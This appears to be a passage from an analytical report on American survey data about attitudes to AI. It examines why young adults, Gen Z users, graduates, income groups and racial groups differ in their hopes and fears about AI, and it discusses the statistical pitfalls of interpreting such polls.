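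Young adults may also expect little from AI because they have become pessimistic about the future in general. The Annenberg results offer some support for this explanation, since the young were more negative in all 13 areas, including medical research. Quinnipiac's poll is evidence against it. Gen Z was no more likely than baby boomers to think that AI would do more harm than good in day-to-day life (55% against 58%), but much more likely to expect fewer jobs, and general pessimism should have affected both answers. The pessimism would also have to be fairly recent, because in 2021 under-30s were the age group most excited about AI. The best test would be to ask the same people about AI and about unrelated matters, such as whether they expect to live better than their parents, and see whether the age gap on AI disappears among people with similar expectations.

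### Age, period and cohort

The remaining possibility is a lasting generational outlook. Perhaps people who reached adulthood as chatbots spread will stay wary of them for life. This would be a cohort effect. To see why repeated surveys cannot fully separate it from age and period effects, suppose that concern depends on all three in straight lines:

concern = a × age + p × year + c × birth year

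Because age and birth year add up to the survey year, adding the same number to a and c and subtracting it from p leaves every predicted answer unchanged. For example, suppose everyone becomes 2 points more worried each year, whatever their age or birth year. Surveys would give the same results if the survey year had no effect, but each year of age added 2 points and people born a year later were 2 points more worried at the same age. Surveying more people would not help, because both explanations predict the same answers.

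The 2023 jump in concern reached every age group within eight months, which is far too fast for ageing or the arrival of new generations to explain, so it was a period effect. Concern later rose among the young and fell among those aged 50 to 64, so a period effect that was equal for everyone cannot explain these later changes.

The rise in concern among young adults also can't have come mainly from new people entering the group. In the 22 months between Pew's surveys of August 2024 and June 2026, about 15% of the group turned 30 and left, and about as many people turned 18 and joined. Even if everyone who joined had been more concerned than excited about AI, and no one who left had been, the share who were more concerned would have risen by only about 15 points. It rose by 16. Realistic differences between those who joined and those who left would explain only a small part of that rise,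 so many young adults must have changed their minds.

People who were under 30 in 2021 were between 22 and 34 by June 2026, so they fall into two of Pew's age groups, in which 55% and 51% were more concerned than excited about AI. Unless people in their early thirties differ greatly from those in their forties, about half of this generation was more concerned than excited in 2026, up from 31% in 2021, so any outlook on AI specific to their generation developed in adulthood.

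Events between 2024 and 2026 may have affected young adults more strongly and made them permanently more worried about AI, or their worry may fade once they settle into careers. Present data fit both possibilities equally well. If the change is permanent, people who were 25 in 2026 will be more worried at 35 than those who were a few years older or younger. If the worry is typical of the start of working life, theirs will fade and the next group of 25-year-olds will be worried instead.

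A panel study, which follows the same individuals, could show how many people changed their minds in each direction, which group averages cannot. A rise from 39% to 55% could mean that 16% of young adults became more concerned and nobody became less so, which would suggest a firm change of mind. It could equally mean that 30% became more concerned and 14% became less so, which would suggest that many people hold their views loosely. The job explanation would gain support if a panel showed that young people became worried after a failed job search. It would lose support if their worry came before they looked for work, or rose as much among people who found a job easily. Comparing each person with their own earlier answers would also rule out stable differences in temperament as the reason for the change.

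Some members of Pew's panel have probably answered the concern question more than once, but the published results give only the shares for each group. Pew could link each person's answers over time, though people drop out and those who stay may differ from those who leave. Linked answers would still not separate a generation's outlook from a stage of life, because every panel member gets a year older with each calendar year. That will take observations of several generations at the same ages, and the first adults to start work after ChatGPT's release will not reach their forties until about 2040.

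## Why many young people use AI often and distrust it

Young adults have become more worried about AI but have kept using it. Abrams (2026), in *The kids are right about AI*, describes young people as both the heaviest users of AI and its strongest opponents. The claim about use is only roughly right, because adults in their thirties and forties use AI at least as much. It is also puzzling that young people would combine heavy use with strong opposition, because frequent users tend to like AI more than other people do.

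### How Gen Z's feelings changed between 2025 and 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from two surveys of Gen Z that the polling company Gallup ran with the Walton Family Foundation, a charity that funds education projects, and GSV Ventures, an investor in education technology. Gallup surveyed 3,465 people aged 13 to 28 in March 2025 for *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence*, and 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 between 24 February and 4 March 2026 for *The AI Paradox* (2026). It drew both samples from its probability panel and reached those under 18 through parents on the panel.

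Respondents said whether they agreed that AI made them feel each of several emotions. Gallup added curiosity to the list in 2026.

| AI makes them feel | All, 2025 | All, 2026 | Daily users, 2026 | Non-users, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 36% | 22% | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% | 38% | 2% |
| Angry | 22% | 31% | 18% | 59% |
| Anxious | 41% | 42% | 28% | 60% |
| Curious | – | 49% | 69% | 28% |

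The margin of error for a change between the two years is about 4 points, so excitement and hope clearly fell and anger clearly rose, while anxiety stayed level. The share using AI at least weekly also changed little, from 47% in 2025 to 51% in 2026.

Both surveys covered people born between 1997 and 2012, so a new generation did not cause the change. Ageing explains little of it, although the group was a year older in 2026 and older members of Gen Z are warier. The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 83% of Gen Z adults and 74% of school students thought AI was likely to make learning harder. The two groups are roughly eight years apart on average, so the 9-point difference amounts to about one point per year of age, while anger rose by 9 points in one year.

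School students were also more likely than Gen Z adults to use AI every week (56% against 48%). In 2025 they were more often excited than anxious, while the reverse was true of the adults. According to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), the Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski said the oldest members of Gen Z were the angriest and suggested this was because prospects for entry-level workers were poorer. The share of Gen Z workers who thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed its benefits rose from 37% to 48%, and the share who thought the opposite fell from 20% to 15%.

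Daily users were far more positive than non-users, but their excitement also fell by 18 points in a year and their hope by 11, each with a margin of error of about 9 points. Hrynowski told The 74 that daily users had become angrier, but Gallup reported no significant change in their anger or anxiety.

Less enthusiastic newcomers could account for part of the drop in excitement, since daily users grew from 19% to 22% of Gen Z. But if all the daily users of 2025 had kept using AI daily and felt the same about it, and none of the newcomers was excited, the excited share would have fallen only from 62% to about 54%. It fell to 44%, so either many daily users became less excited about AI or many of the most excited ones stopped using it every day.

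### Why individuals and age groups show opposite patterns

The link between use and approval also appears among adults of all ages. In its summer 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked how often people had used AI in the past month and what effect they expected it to have on the United States over ten years. "Heavy" users had used it many times or almost every day, and "light" users less often.

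| Group | Positive | Equally positive and negative | Negative | Not sure | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 29% | 37% | 29% | 5% | – |
| Light users | 14% | 39% | 40% | 7% | – |
| Non-users | 9% | 22% | 54% | 15% | – |
| Ages 18–29 | 11% | 34% | 47% | 9% | 37% |
| Ages 30–49 | 21% | 30% | 42% | 6% | 46% |
| Ages 50–64 | 14% | 39% | 40% | 7% | 29% |
| Ages 65 and over | 21% | 37% | 30% | 12% | 21% |

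Heavy users were much less negative than non-users. Yet adults under 30 were much more negative than the oldest group, even though they included more heavy users. Both can be true if younger adults are more negative at every level of use. Annenberg publishes its results by age and by use but not by both together, so the negative shares in the next table are hypothetical. The amounts of use are real, and the bottom row matches the survey.

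| Use in the past month | Share of under-30s | Negative view among them | Share of those 65 and over | Negative view among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 37% | 38% | 21% | 16% |
| Light | 48% | 50% | 45% | 28% |
| None | 15% | 59% | 34% | 41% |
| All | 100% | 47% | 100% | 30% |

Within each age group, people who use AI more are less negative about it, but young people are more negative than older people at each level of use. Concluding from the age figures that using AI makes people dislike it would be an example of the "ecological fallacy", the mistake of assuming that a pattern among groups also holds among the individuals in them.

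Based on Annenberg's figures, 38% of under-30s and 42% of people 65 and over would view AI negatively if their views depended only on how often they used it. That would make the young 4 points less negative than the old, but they were 17 points more negative. Their heavier use therefore probably hides part of the age divide, which would likely be wider among people who use AI equally often.

People aged 30 to 49 were at least as likely as under-30s to be heavy users in Annenberg's survey, and Gottfried and colleagues found that 34% of them used chatbots daily, compared with 31% of under-30s. But they were almost twice as likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country, so something other than the amount of use must make the youngest adults more pessimistic.

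Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the link between using AI more and viewing it less negatively remains after controls for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. When the researchers considered both how much people had used AI and how much they had heard about it, only use predicted a less negative view. Such controls cannot show whether use leads to approval or the reverse, a limitation that *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) acknowledges in its own analysis of Pew data.

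### Necessity and self-selection

Young people may use AI often without enthusiasm because they feel they have no choice. In *Frustration, Skepticism* (Walsh, 2026), an Education Week interview, Hrynowski argues that students who are nervous or angry about AI still recognise that they will need it for study and work. The share of school students who expected to need AI skills for further education rose from 47% to 52% in a year. The strongest evidence for this explanation is that use held steady while excitement fell. If people used AI only because they liked it, use should have fallen too.

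As this account predicts, disliking AI seems to have kept only a minority of students at one American liberal arts college from using it. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) compares what students wrote about AI with whether they had used it for their studies that semester. Between 69% and 85% of those who wrote negatively had used it, compared with 87% to 100% of those who wrote positively. Only 48% of respondents answered the optional question asking for their views, and the figures show whether students used AI at all, not how often.

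Necessity is a less convincing explanation for why young adults are more negative than older ones. Gottfried and colleagues found that 41% of employed under-30s used chatbots for work, almost the same as the 43% of workers aged 30 to 49. *Only 18% of Gen Z workers want to build AI skills* (Lin, 2026) describes a survey of more than 1,800 white-collar workers in which Gen Z was less likely to use AI at work than any older generation, at 58% compared with 67% of Gen X. Much of young people's use is also voluntary. A third of under-30s use chatbots for fun, and a fifth use them for emotional support or advice.

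Attitudes can also affect use, because people who already like AI choose to use it often and people who dislike it avoid it. This self-selection is consistent with the hostility of Gen Z's non-users, 59% of whom said AI made them angry although they had no regular experience of it. The college figures also show some self-selection, since students with positive views were more likely to be users. But self-selection alone does not explain why so many critics use AI or why enthusiasm fell among daily users.

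### What using AI does to opinion

Experiments can separate the effect of using AI from self-selection, because the researchers decide who uses it. For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. In July 2023 they asked everyone to improve an email, judge two opposing arguments and answer questions about a difficult text. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the other half not to.

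Those who used ChatGPT were 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as beneficial to themselves and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. Using AI can therefore improve people's opinion of it, so self-selection does not fully explain why users are more favourable. But Haslberger and colleagues asked their questions straight after the tasks, so the experiment does not show how long the effect lasts. Most participants were also occasional users, and a useful half-hour with AI may impress them more than it would impress frequent users.

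Two other experiments suggest that using AI has a limited effect on opinion, which depends on what people do with the tool. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) gave some of their 220 participants a short conversation with a chatbot in April 2023. Those participants feared the chatbot less and enjoyed it more, but were no more hopeful about what AI could do for society. In *Use matters*, Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski (2025) found that three 20-minute sessions with ChatGPT increased participants' acceptance of AI, especially when they followed a guided exploration instead of using it to get something done. A student who uses a chatbot mainly to finish an essay may therefore gain less enthusiasm than one who is shown how to explore it.

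Young people might also distrust AI because using it shows them its faults. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Gen Z who agreed that AI could help them work faster fell from 66% to 56%, and the share who thought it could help them learn faster fell from 53% to 46%. Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* (2026) reports that the share who expected it to help them come up with new ideas fell from 42% to 31%, while the share who expected it to hurt that ability rose only from 36% to 38%. Young people mostly lost confidence in AI's benefits, even though the tools had improved.

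Daily users see faults as well as benefits. In the 2025 survey, 43% of them said AI hurt their ability to think carefully about information, and 33% said it helped. But the people who used AI most were the least negative about it, which suggests that exposing faults is not the main effect of experience. Experience may still have contributed to the fall in their excitement, as the novelty wore off or their early expectations proved too high.

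Using AI can make people more favourable towards it while other influences make everyone more sceptical. *ChatGPT use reduces uncertainty on healthcare AI* describes research by Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025), which found that people who had used ChatGPT were more likely to move from being undecided about AI in healthcare to seeing benefits, but that scepticism in general grew over the same period. A similar combination would explain why Gen Z's daily users remain much more positive than non-users but are less positive than daily users were a year earlier.

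### Personal benefit and harm to others

People may also use AI because it helps them, yet believe that it harms society. In the British experiment, using ChatGPT did not make people more afraid for their own jobs, but it did increase their support for government retraining programmes. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that participants expected to gain from AI themselves but worried about people who would lose from it. The University of St. Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* points out that people may become more afraid for their own jobs as companies adopt AI more widely.

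Annenberg's figures partly fit this account. Heavy users were much more likely than non-users to expect AI to benefit education (44% against 14%), where they may have seen it help. The two groups had almost the same expectations about jobs, privacy and local data centres, with 57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users expecting harm to jobs. The Phoenix Center, a think tank in Washington, argues that people who use AI heavily at work take the risk to jobs more seriously than light users. Annenberg's spring survey offers little support for this. Among people with jobs, about 42% of heavy users, 38% of light users and 46% of non-users worried about losing their job or some of their hours.

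Competition can sharpen the conflict between personal and social interests. A student might prefer that nobody in the class used AI, but still use it to keep up with those who do. In 2026, 41% of school students told Gallup that most or all of their classmates used AI when they were not supposed to, up from 32% in 2025. Rogelberg reports in *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy* that nearly 80% of Gen Z respondents in a survey led by the Wharton business school thought AI was making people lazier, although their own use had increased.

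This conflict explains how a person can both use AI and distrust it, but not why young people distrust it more. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, people in every age group were more pessimistic about society than about their own lives, by 7 to 11 points.

Young people may distrust AI for reasons other than their own use of it, such as the weak market for first jobs. Hrynowski told The 74 that social media may also contribute, since many of them grew up amid warnings that platforms they used every day were harming them. That may have taught them early that a product can be useful and hard to avoid but still harmful. Gallup's surveys did not test this idea. If it is right, young people who think social media harmed them should be warier of AI than other young people who use AI equally often.

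### How a single scale hides mixed feelings

Many surveys place people on one scale from positive to negative, which measures roughly the difference between their hope and their fear:

balance = hope − fear

Suppose people rate each feeling from 0 to 10. Someone who rates both at 8 has a balance of 0, and so does someone who rates both at 1. The first person is ambivalent and the second is close to indifferent, but a single scale gives them the same score.

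In its 2025 survey, Gallup asked separately about excitement, hope, anxiety and anger. Among Gen Z, 26% felt only positive emotions about AI, 30% felt only negative ones, 17% felt at least one of each, and 27% felt none of the four. If everyone in the last two groups chose the middle of a single scale from negative to positive, 44% would be there, but only about four in ten of them would have mixed feelings.

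A single scale also cannot show whether opinion has worsened because hope fell or because fear rose. Among Gen Z's daily users, hope and excitement fell while anxiety and anger did not change significantly. The distinction matters because reassurance about AI's dangers would do little for people who have stopped expecting much from it.

Asking about excitement and anxiety separately reveals ambivalence only if researchers also report how many people felt both. In 2026, 22% of Gen Z were excited about AI and 42% were anxious about it, so anywhere from none to 22% could have felt both. Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they see, which makes them look ambivalent. Researchers could check for this by asking about feelings that rarely go together, such as boredom and fascination, and counting the people who report both.

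People with mixed views of AI can trust it about as little as its critics do. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a small study of university students, found that most saw AI's effect on society as both positive and negative. Their average trust in ChatGPT was 3.02, about the same as the 3.10 among students with a negative view and below the 3.55 among those with a positive one. Treating their mixed answers as mild approval would have overstated how much they trusted ChatGPT.

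People can get used to AI without expecting it to do society any good. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports a survey of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34 in July and August 2026. In it, 71% were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier, and 27% believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. The 71% includes people whose comfort had not changed, some of whom may have been uneasy in both years.

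## Education, income and occupation

Graduates, like young adults, use AI more than other people. They are also more optimistic about it, unlike young adults, but are more likely to want the government to control it. Whether graduates or non-graduates seem warier therefore depends on the question. The table shows results by education, household income and job type from the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll. The job-type columns cover employed people, who classified their own jobs. A dash means Quinnipiac published no figure.

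| View | Degree | No degree | Under $50,000 | $50,000–100,000 | $100,000–200,000 | Over $200,000 | White-collar | Blue-collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excited about AI | 43% | 31% | 29% | 35% | 36% | 52% | – | – |
| More good than harm in daily life | 40% | 31% | 26% | 38% | 37% | 52% | 43% | 32% |
| More harm than good in daily life | 51% | 58% | 60% | 55% | 55% | 41% | 50% | 59% |
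| More harm than good in health care | 39% | 47% | 54% | 45% | 45% | 29% | 38% | 44% |
| More harm than good in education | 64% | 64% | 62% | 63% | 71% | 62% | 68% | 62% |
| Fewer job opportunities | 73% | 68% | 72% | 76% | 71% | 63% | 71% | 73% |
| Own job may become obsolete (employed) | 30% | 30% | 30% | 32% | 31% | 21% | 32% | 22% |
| Government not doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 71% | 74% | 74% | 77% | 75% | – | – |
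| AI's leaders do not represent my interests | 54% | 43% | 45% | 53% | 52% | 48% | – | – |
| Uses AI at work (employed) | 50% | 22% | 11% | 27% | 41% | 62% | 49% | 18% |

Graduates were 12 percentage points more likely than other people to be excited about AI and 7 points less likely to expect harm in their daily lives. They were 9 points more likely to say that the government was doing too little. If about a third of the respondents were graduates, these gaps have margins of error of 6 or 7 points, so the 7-point gap on harm could be due to chance. These answers don't conflict, because someone can expect to benefit from AI and still think the rules are too weak.

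Among respondents in households with incomes above $200,000 a year, 52% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 26% in households below $50,000. This 26-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 12 points because few respondents were in the top group. It also compares extremes, whereas the education figures divide the whole population in two. If 35% of respondents were in the lowest income group, 28% and 25% in the middle two and 12% in the highest, dividing them at $100,000 would give about 31% below and 42% above that line. The gap would then be 11 points, slightly more than the 9 points between graduates and non-graduates.

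Optimism was almost the same in the two middle income groups, so it does not rise steadily with income, and most of the difference is at the top and the bottom. Income made hardly any difference to views on regulation.

### Polls on job losses that seem to conflict

Polls appear to disagree about whether graduates or non-graduates are more afraid of losing work to AI. In a May survey of workers and students by SurveyMonkey (2026) for CNBC, 25% of workers with a degree said AI made their job feel less secure, compared with 16% of those without one. In an early June poll of 2,585 registered voters for the news service The Center Square (2026), however, 40% of those with no more than a high school education were "very concerned" about AI replacing their jobs, compared with 36% of all voters.

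That same week, Ipsos (2026) asked 4,531 adults for Reuters how concerned they were that AI would put "me or someone in my household out of work", and 53% were concerned. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that this worry was fairly even across education levels. Da Costa's later article, *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*, wrongly describes graduates as the most worried. Reuters reported a difference in AI use instead, with 50% of graduates and 34% of other people using it regularly.

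| Poll | Who answered | Whose job | Result by education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March | Employed adults | Their own | Concerned: 30% of graduates, 30% of others |
| SurveyMonkey, May | Workers | Their own | Feels less secure: 25% of graduates, 16% of others |
| The Center Square, June | Registered voters | Their own, perhaps others' too | Very concerned: 40% with high school or less, 36% of all voters |
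| Reuters, June | All adults | Their own or a household member's | Concerned: fairly even |

The polls conflict partly because they count different strengths of concern. The Center Square's education figures count only people who were "very concerned". On Quinnipiac's question about people's own jobs, 12% of non-graduates and 7% of graduates were very concerned, but 18% and 23% were somewhat concerned, so 30% of each group was concerned overall. YouGov's spring survey found the same pattern when it asked about jobs in general being replaced. Polls that report only strong concern will tend to make non-graduates look more worried than graduates.

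The gap between graduates and non-graduates in The Center Square's poll is also small. The poll found that 38% of people with "no college degree" were very concerned. If that group includes all non-graduates and makes up 60% of voters, then about 33% of graduates were very concerned. That 5-point gap has a margin of error of about 4 points, even before allowing for weighting.

The polls also differ in whose jobs their questions cover. The Center Square reports that 72% of people aged 65 and over were concerned about AI replacing their own jobs or those of others in the community. Most people that age have retired, so many must have been thinking of other people's jobs. Reuters' household question can hide a class difference, because a builder who lives with an accountant may be worried about the accountant's job.

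CNBC asked how secure people felt at the time, which depends on the job market as well as on AI. In the same survey, 59% of graduates called the market fair or poor, compared with 51% of all workers. OPB's *It's a bad time to hunt for new jobs* (2026) reports that Gallup found graduates' optimism about the job market at its lowest since 2013, and the gap between graduates and non-graduates at its widest since 2001. Graduates who struggle to change jobs may blame AI for a wider slump. SurveyMonkey usually recruits people who are already using its website, so its sample is weaker evidence than a probability panel.

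A fifth poll, Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), separates people's own jobs from work in general. Ipsos ran it in June for Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal advocacy group, using a probability panel of 1,533 people who had a job or wanted one. Among all respondents with jobs, 34% expected AI to improve their job, 24% expected it to make the job harder or less satisfying, 6% expected it to replace them, and 34% expected no effect.

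Workers' expectations of how AI would affect their jobs varied with education and pay. According to Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), 46% of graduates expected AI to improve their job, compared with 19% of workers with a high school education. Semafor reports that about 40% of workers making $100,000 or more expected an improvement, compared with 19% of those making under $50,000. Ten per cent of low-paid workers and 5% of high-paid workers expected AI to replace them. This difference is barely larger than its likely margin of error, and some of it may reflect race, since Black workers expected replacement more often than white workers.

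About two-thirds of workers at every level of education and income expected AI to make work in general worse. The question may have hidden some differences, because it offered only two answers, each combining several claims. A worker who expected AI both to remove dull tasks and to eliminate jobs had to pick one answer.

In Groundwork's poll, 41% of unemployed people said AI was having a negative effect on their line of work, compared with 27% of those with jobs. If AI has already displaced some workers, polls of employed people, such as Quinnipiac's and CNBC's, leave out many of those it has harmed most.

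### Whether exposed workers worry more

Language models work with text, code and data, so they can do more of an accountant's tasks than a roofer's. Economists often measure an occupation's exposure to AI by how many of its tasks a language model could help people finish in half the time without doing them worse. If exposure makes people worry, white-collar workers should fear for their own jobs more than blue-collar workers do.

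Several surveys support this prediction. In a Quinnipiac poll, white-collar workers were 10 points more likely than blue-collar workers to say their job might become obsolete, though the margin of error is about 9 points. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) analysed a survey of 8,234 adults in the United States, Britain, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey. It found that 40% of white-collar workers and 29% of manual and service workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years. Those figures combine the four countries, so the gap may partly reflect greater worry in countries with more white-collar respondents.

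Differences between industries are larger. In CNBC's May survey, 37% of technology workers and 25% of those in finance and business services said AI made their job less secure, compared with 9% in construction and the skilled trades. But *Only one in five workers feel like their jobs are safe* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that people in manufacturing, construction, transportation and warehousing were the least confident that their jobs were safe, so their insecurity seems to have causes other than AI.

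The most detailed evidence comes from *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed about 25,000 American workers in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026. Workers estimated the percentage chance that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average was 21% in more exposed occupations and 16% in less exposed ones, but estimates varied widely. Among people who did not use AI at work, 53% put the chance below 5%, so a minority with much higher estimates raised the average.

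Among people who used AI at work, ten extra hours of use a week went with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the chance of losing their job. This held within broad occupational groups and after controls for education, age, gender and race. Hartley and colleagues suggest that workers learn from using AI how much of their job it can do. Workers with above-average fear more often used AI for programming and mathematics, while those with below-average fear more often used it for writing. Among AI users, software developers put their chance of losing their job at 26% and lawyers, of whom the survey had only 69, put theirs at 11%. Language models can do much of the work in both professions, but lawyers may feel protected because courts and clients still require a qualified person.

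The same study found no measurable job losses to match these fears. In data up to 2025, neither layoffs nor job advertisements changed significantly more in exposed occupations than in others after ChatGPT's release. Advertisements did fall significantly under a different measure of exposure, but the researchers trusted that measure less because it depended on how much people already used AI.

The white-collar and blue-collar labels also leave out many workers. A quarter of Quinnipiac's employed respondents called their job "something else", and 2% gave no answer. Overall, 30% of employed respondents were concerned about their own jobs, which implies that about 37% of these remaining workers were, a higher share than among white-collar workers. Rounding could change the 37% figure by several points. Many of these workers may have jobs in shops, restaurants or care homes. Among employed respondents,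 28% of non-graduates chose "something else", compared with 18% of graduates, which helps explain why people with and without degrees were equally worried about their own jobs.

### What the better paid expect to gain

Workers exposed to AI can also benefit if it makes them more productive and their employers still need them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that pay inequality may grow if AI mainly complements high earners. Elizabeth Pancotti of Groundwork argues in *New Groundwork Polling Shows Workers Not Sold on AI in the Workplace* that the workers who expect the rewards are "already high earners in white-collar jobs". On this account, well-paid white-collar workers should be more optimistic than low-paid ones whose jobs are equally exposed, and well-paid blue-collar workers should be more optimistic than other blue-collar workers.

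Employed people in the richest households were the most likely to use AI at work, at 62%, and the least likely to worry that it would make their job obsolete, at 21%. In the other three income groups, between 30% and 32% were worried. The difference is about as large as its margin of error, but it is the opposite of what exposure alone would predict, because high earners tend to do the kind of work that language models can do.

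Higher earners may also worry less because they could cope with losing a job. In December 2025, Americans put their chance of finding a new job if they lost their current one at 43% on average, the lowest since the Federal Reserve Bank of New York began asking in 2013 (Fortune, 2026). People without degrees and those earning less than $100,000 were among the least confident. None of these polls measured both savings and fear of AI, so the idea that savings reduce worry remains untested.

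In the richest households, 66% expected AI to do more good than harm in health care, compared with 34% in the poorest. Neither expected gains at work nor savings easily explain such a large gap. Social position could explain it, since people with good insurance and doctors may expect AI to improve their care, while people who struggle to see a doctor may expect to get software instead.

High earners also use AI more, and frequent users tend to be more optimistic. In SurveyMonkey's August survey for CNBC, daily users were more likely than people who never used AI at work to say it made their job more secure (27% against 4%), but also more likely to say it made their job less secure (22% against 10%). Hartley and colleagues found that heavier users feared job loss more, but they asked only about the chance of losing a job, so the two results are compatible.

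Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) describes a poll in which 52% of workers earning under $50,000 were fearful or unclear about how AI could affect their jobs. The poll covered only low-paid workers, so it does not show whether low pay makes people more worried.

### Knowledge of harms and trust in regulation

Graduates may want more regulation because they know more about what can go wrong. If so, they should be more pessimistic about particular harms, such as threats to privacy, without disliking AI in general. White-collar workers should differ from blue-collar workers in the same way, but only to the extent that they know more. An earlier Elon University poll about AI's effects by 2040 fits the prediction for graduates. Graduates were more likely than people with a high school education or less to expect harm to privacy, elections, civility and economic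 equality. But they were also more likely to expect AI to improve people's everyday work tasks (46% compared with 21%).

Quinnipiac found a similar pattern by self-rated knowledge. Half of those who said they knew "a great deal" about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who knew "hardly anything". But those who said they knew a great deal were also more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives (40% against 22%). People who say they know more about AI seem to have stronger opinions about both its benefits and its dangers.

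Self-rated knowledge of AI had its clearest effect on trust in the people building it. Among those who said they knew a great deal, 64% said that AI's leaders did not represent their interests, compared with 29% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Graduates were 11 points more likely than non-graduates to hold this view, and they rated their knowledge higher. If the view depended only on self-rated knowledge, about 50% of graduates and 45% of non-graduates would have held it. Knowledge could therefore account for about 5 of the 11 points, assuming that people can judge how much they know.

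Some evidence also suggests that education does not mainly teach people about AI's dangers. Graduates were no more negative than other people about AI in education, where they might be expected to know the problems. They were also less likely to say they could "hardly ever" trust information from AI (19% against 32%). *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews studies from Turkey and Spain in which more educated people had more favourable views, often because they understood the technology better and felt more confident with it.

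The remaining explanation is that trust in regulation differs by class. Professionals may be more used to rules that work in their favour, while manual workers may associate regulation with paperwork and distant officials. If so, white-collar workers should support stricter rules more than blue-collar workers do, and support should rise with income. Quinnipiac did not publish its regulation results by job type, but between 74% and 77% of every income group thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. This is strong evidence against an explanation based on income, but it doesn't rule out one based on education.

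Answers that the government does too little are also a poor measure of trust in regulation, since they partly reflect opinions of the government in office. Graduates were also more likely than non-graduates to say that businesses were not open enough about their use of AI (81% against 74%), so distrust of companies may matter as much as trust in officials.

Party explains some of the education gap on regulation, because graduates are more likely to be Democrats, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. In the same poll, Democrats were 29 points more likely than Republicans to say the government was doing too little. If the Democratic share were 10 points higher among graduates than among non-graduates, and the Republican share 10 points lower, party would produce a gap of about 3 points. Producing the full 9-point gap would take differences of about 31 points in both shares.

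### Telling education, income and occupation apart

Education, income and occupation are closely linked. Two-thirds of employed graduates in Quinnipiac's poll had white-collar jobs, compared with 23% of employed non-graduates. The poll's tables break down answers by one trait at a time, so they cannot show how graduates and non-graduates with the same job and income differ. But attitudes sometimes follow different patterns by education, income and occupation, and those differences give some indication of which trait matters.

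The effects of education and income differed most clearly on regulation, where views varied with education but not with income. White-collar workers were more worried about their own jobs than blue-collar workers, while graduates and non-graduates were equally worried, so occupation seems to matter more for this fear than having a degree. Consistent with this, Hartley and colleagues found that heavier AI users were more afraid of losing their jobs, even after controlling for education.

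Education, income and occupation are hardest to separate on the question of daily life, because all three are linked to attitudes in the same direction. A rough calculation limits how much of the education gap occupation can explain. It assumes that the share expecting harm depends only on job type, and that workers in "something else" jobs fall between the white-collar and blue-collar figures. On those assumptions, the different jobs that graduates and non-graduates hold would make graduates 3 or 4 points less likely to expect harm. The actual gap was 7 points, although that figure includes people without jobs. Occupation might therefore explain about half of the gap, and income, education itself or other traits would explain the rest.

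Income cannot be separated from education in the same way, because Quinnipiac did not publish the share of graduates in each income group. Household income is also a loose measure of a person's position at work, since it includes a spouse's earnings and can fall after retirement. Age is unlikely to explain why income groups differ in their views of AI's effect on daily life. In every generation from Gen Z to the baby boomers, between 33% and 40% expected more good than harm, a much narrower range than across income groups.

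People whose education, income and occupation do not follow the usual pattern would provide the best test of which factor shapes attitudes to AI. For example, language models can do little of the work of a well-paid electrician without a degree, but most of the work of a poorly paid copywriter with one. If a job's exposure to AI matters most, the copywriter should be more afraid of losing work. If education itself makes people optimistic about AI, the copywriter should expect more benefit in daily life, and if income does, the electrician should. Quinnipiac's 800 employed respondents would include too few such people for a reliable comparison. Hartley and colleagues recorded education, household income and detailed occupation for a much larger sample, so they could compare job fears among people who differ in only one of the three.

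## Racial and ethnic differences in the United States

White adults are the most negative about AI's effect on society. Income differences alone would predict more negative views among Black and Hispanic adults, because people in poorer households expect less good from AI, and Black and Hispanic households have lower incomes on average than white ones. The table shows Gottfried and colleagues' findings from Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, which asked about AI's effects over the next 20 years. The Asian sample includes only English speakers.

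| Group | Society: negative | Society: positive | Not sure | Own life: negative | Own life: positive | Not sure | Use chatbots daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 15% | 12% | 33% | 21% | 18% | 20% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 18% | 18% | 26% | 23% | 24% | 26% |
| Black | 35% | 15% | 18% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 24% |
| Asian | 24% | 30% | 8% | 20% | 41% | 10% | 47% |

Asian adults were the only group in which optimists outnumbered pessimists, and the ratio was two to one when the question was about their own lives. Black and Hispanic adults gave similar answers. The 8-percentage-point gap between white and Black adults on harm to society has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

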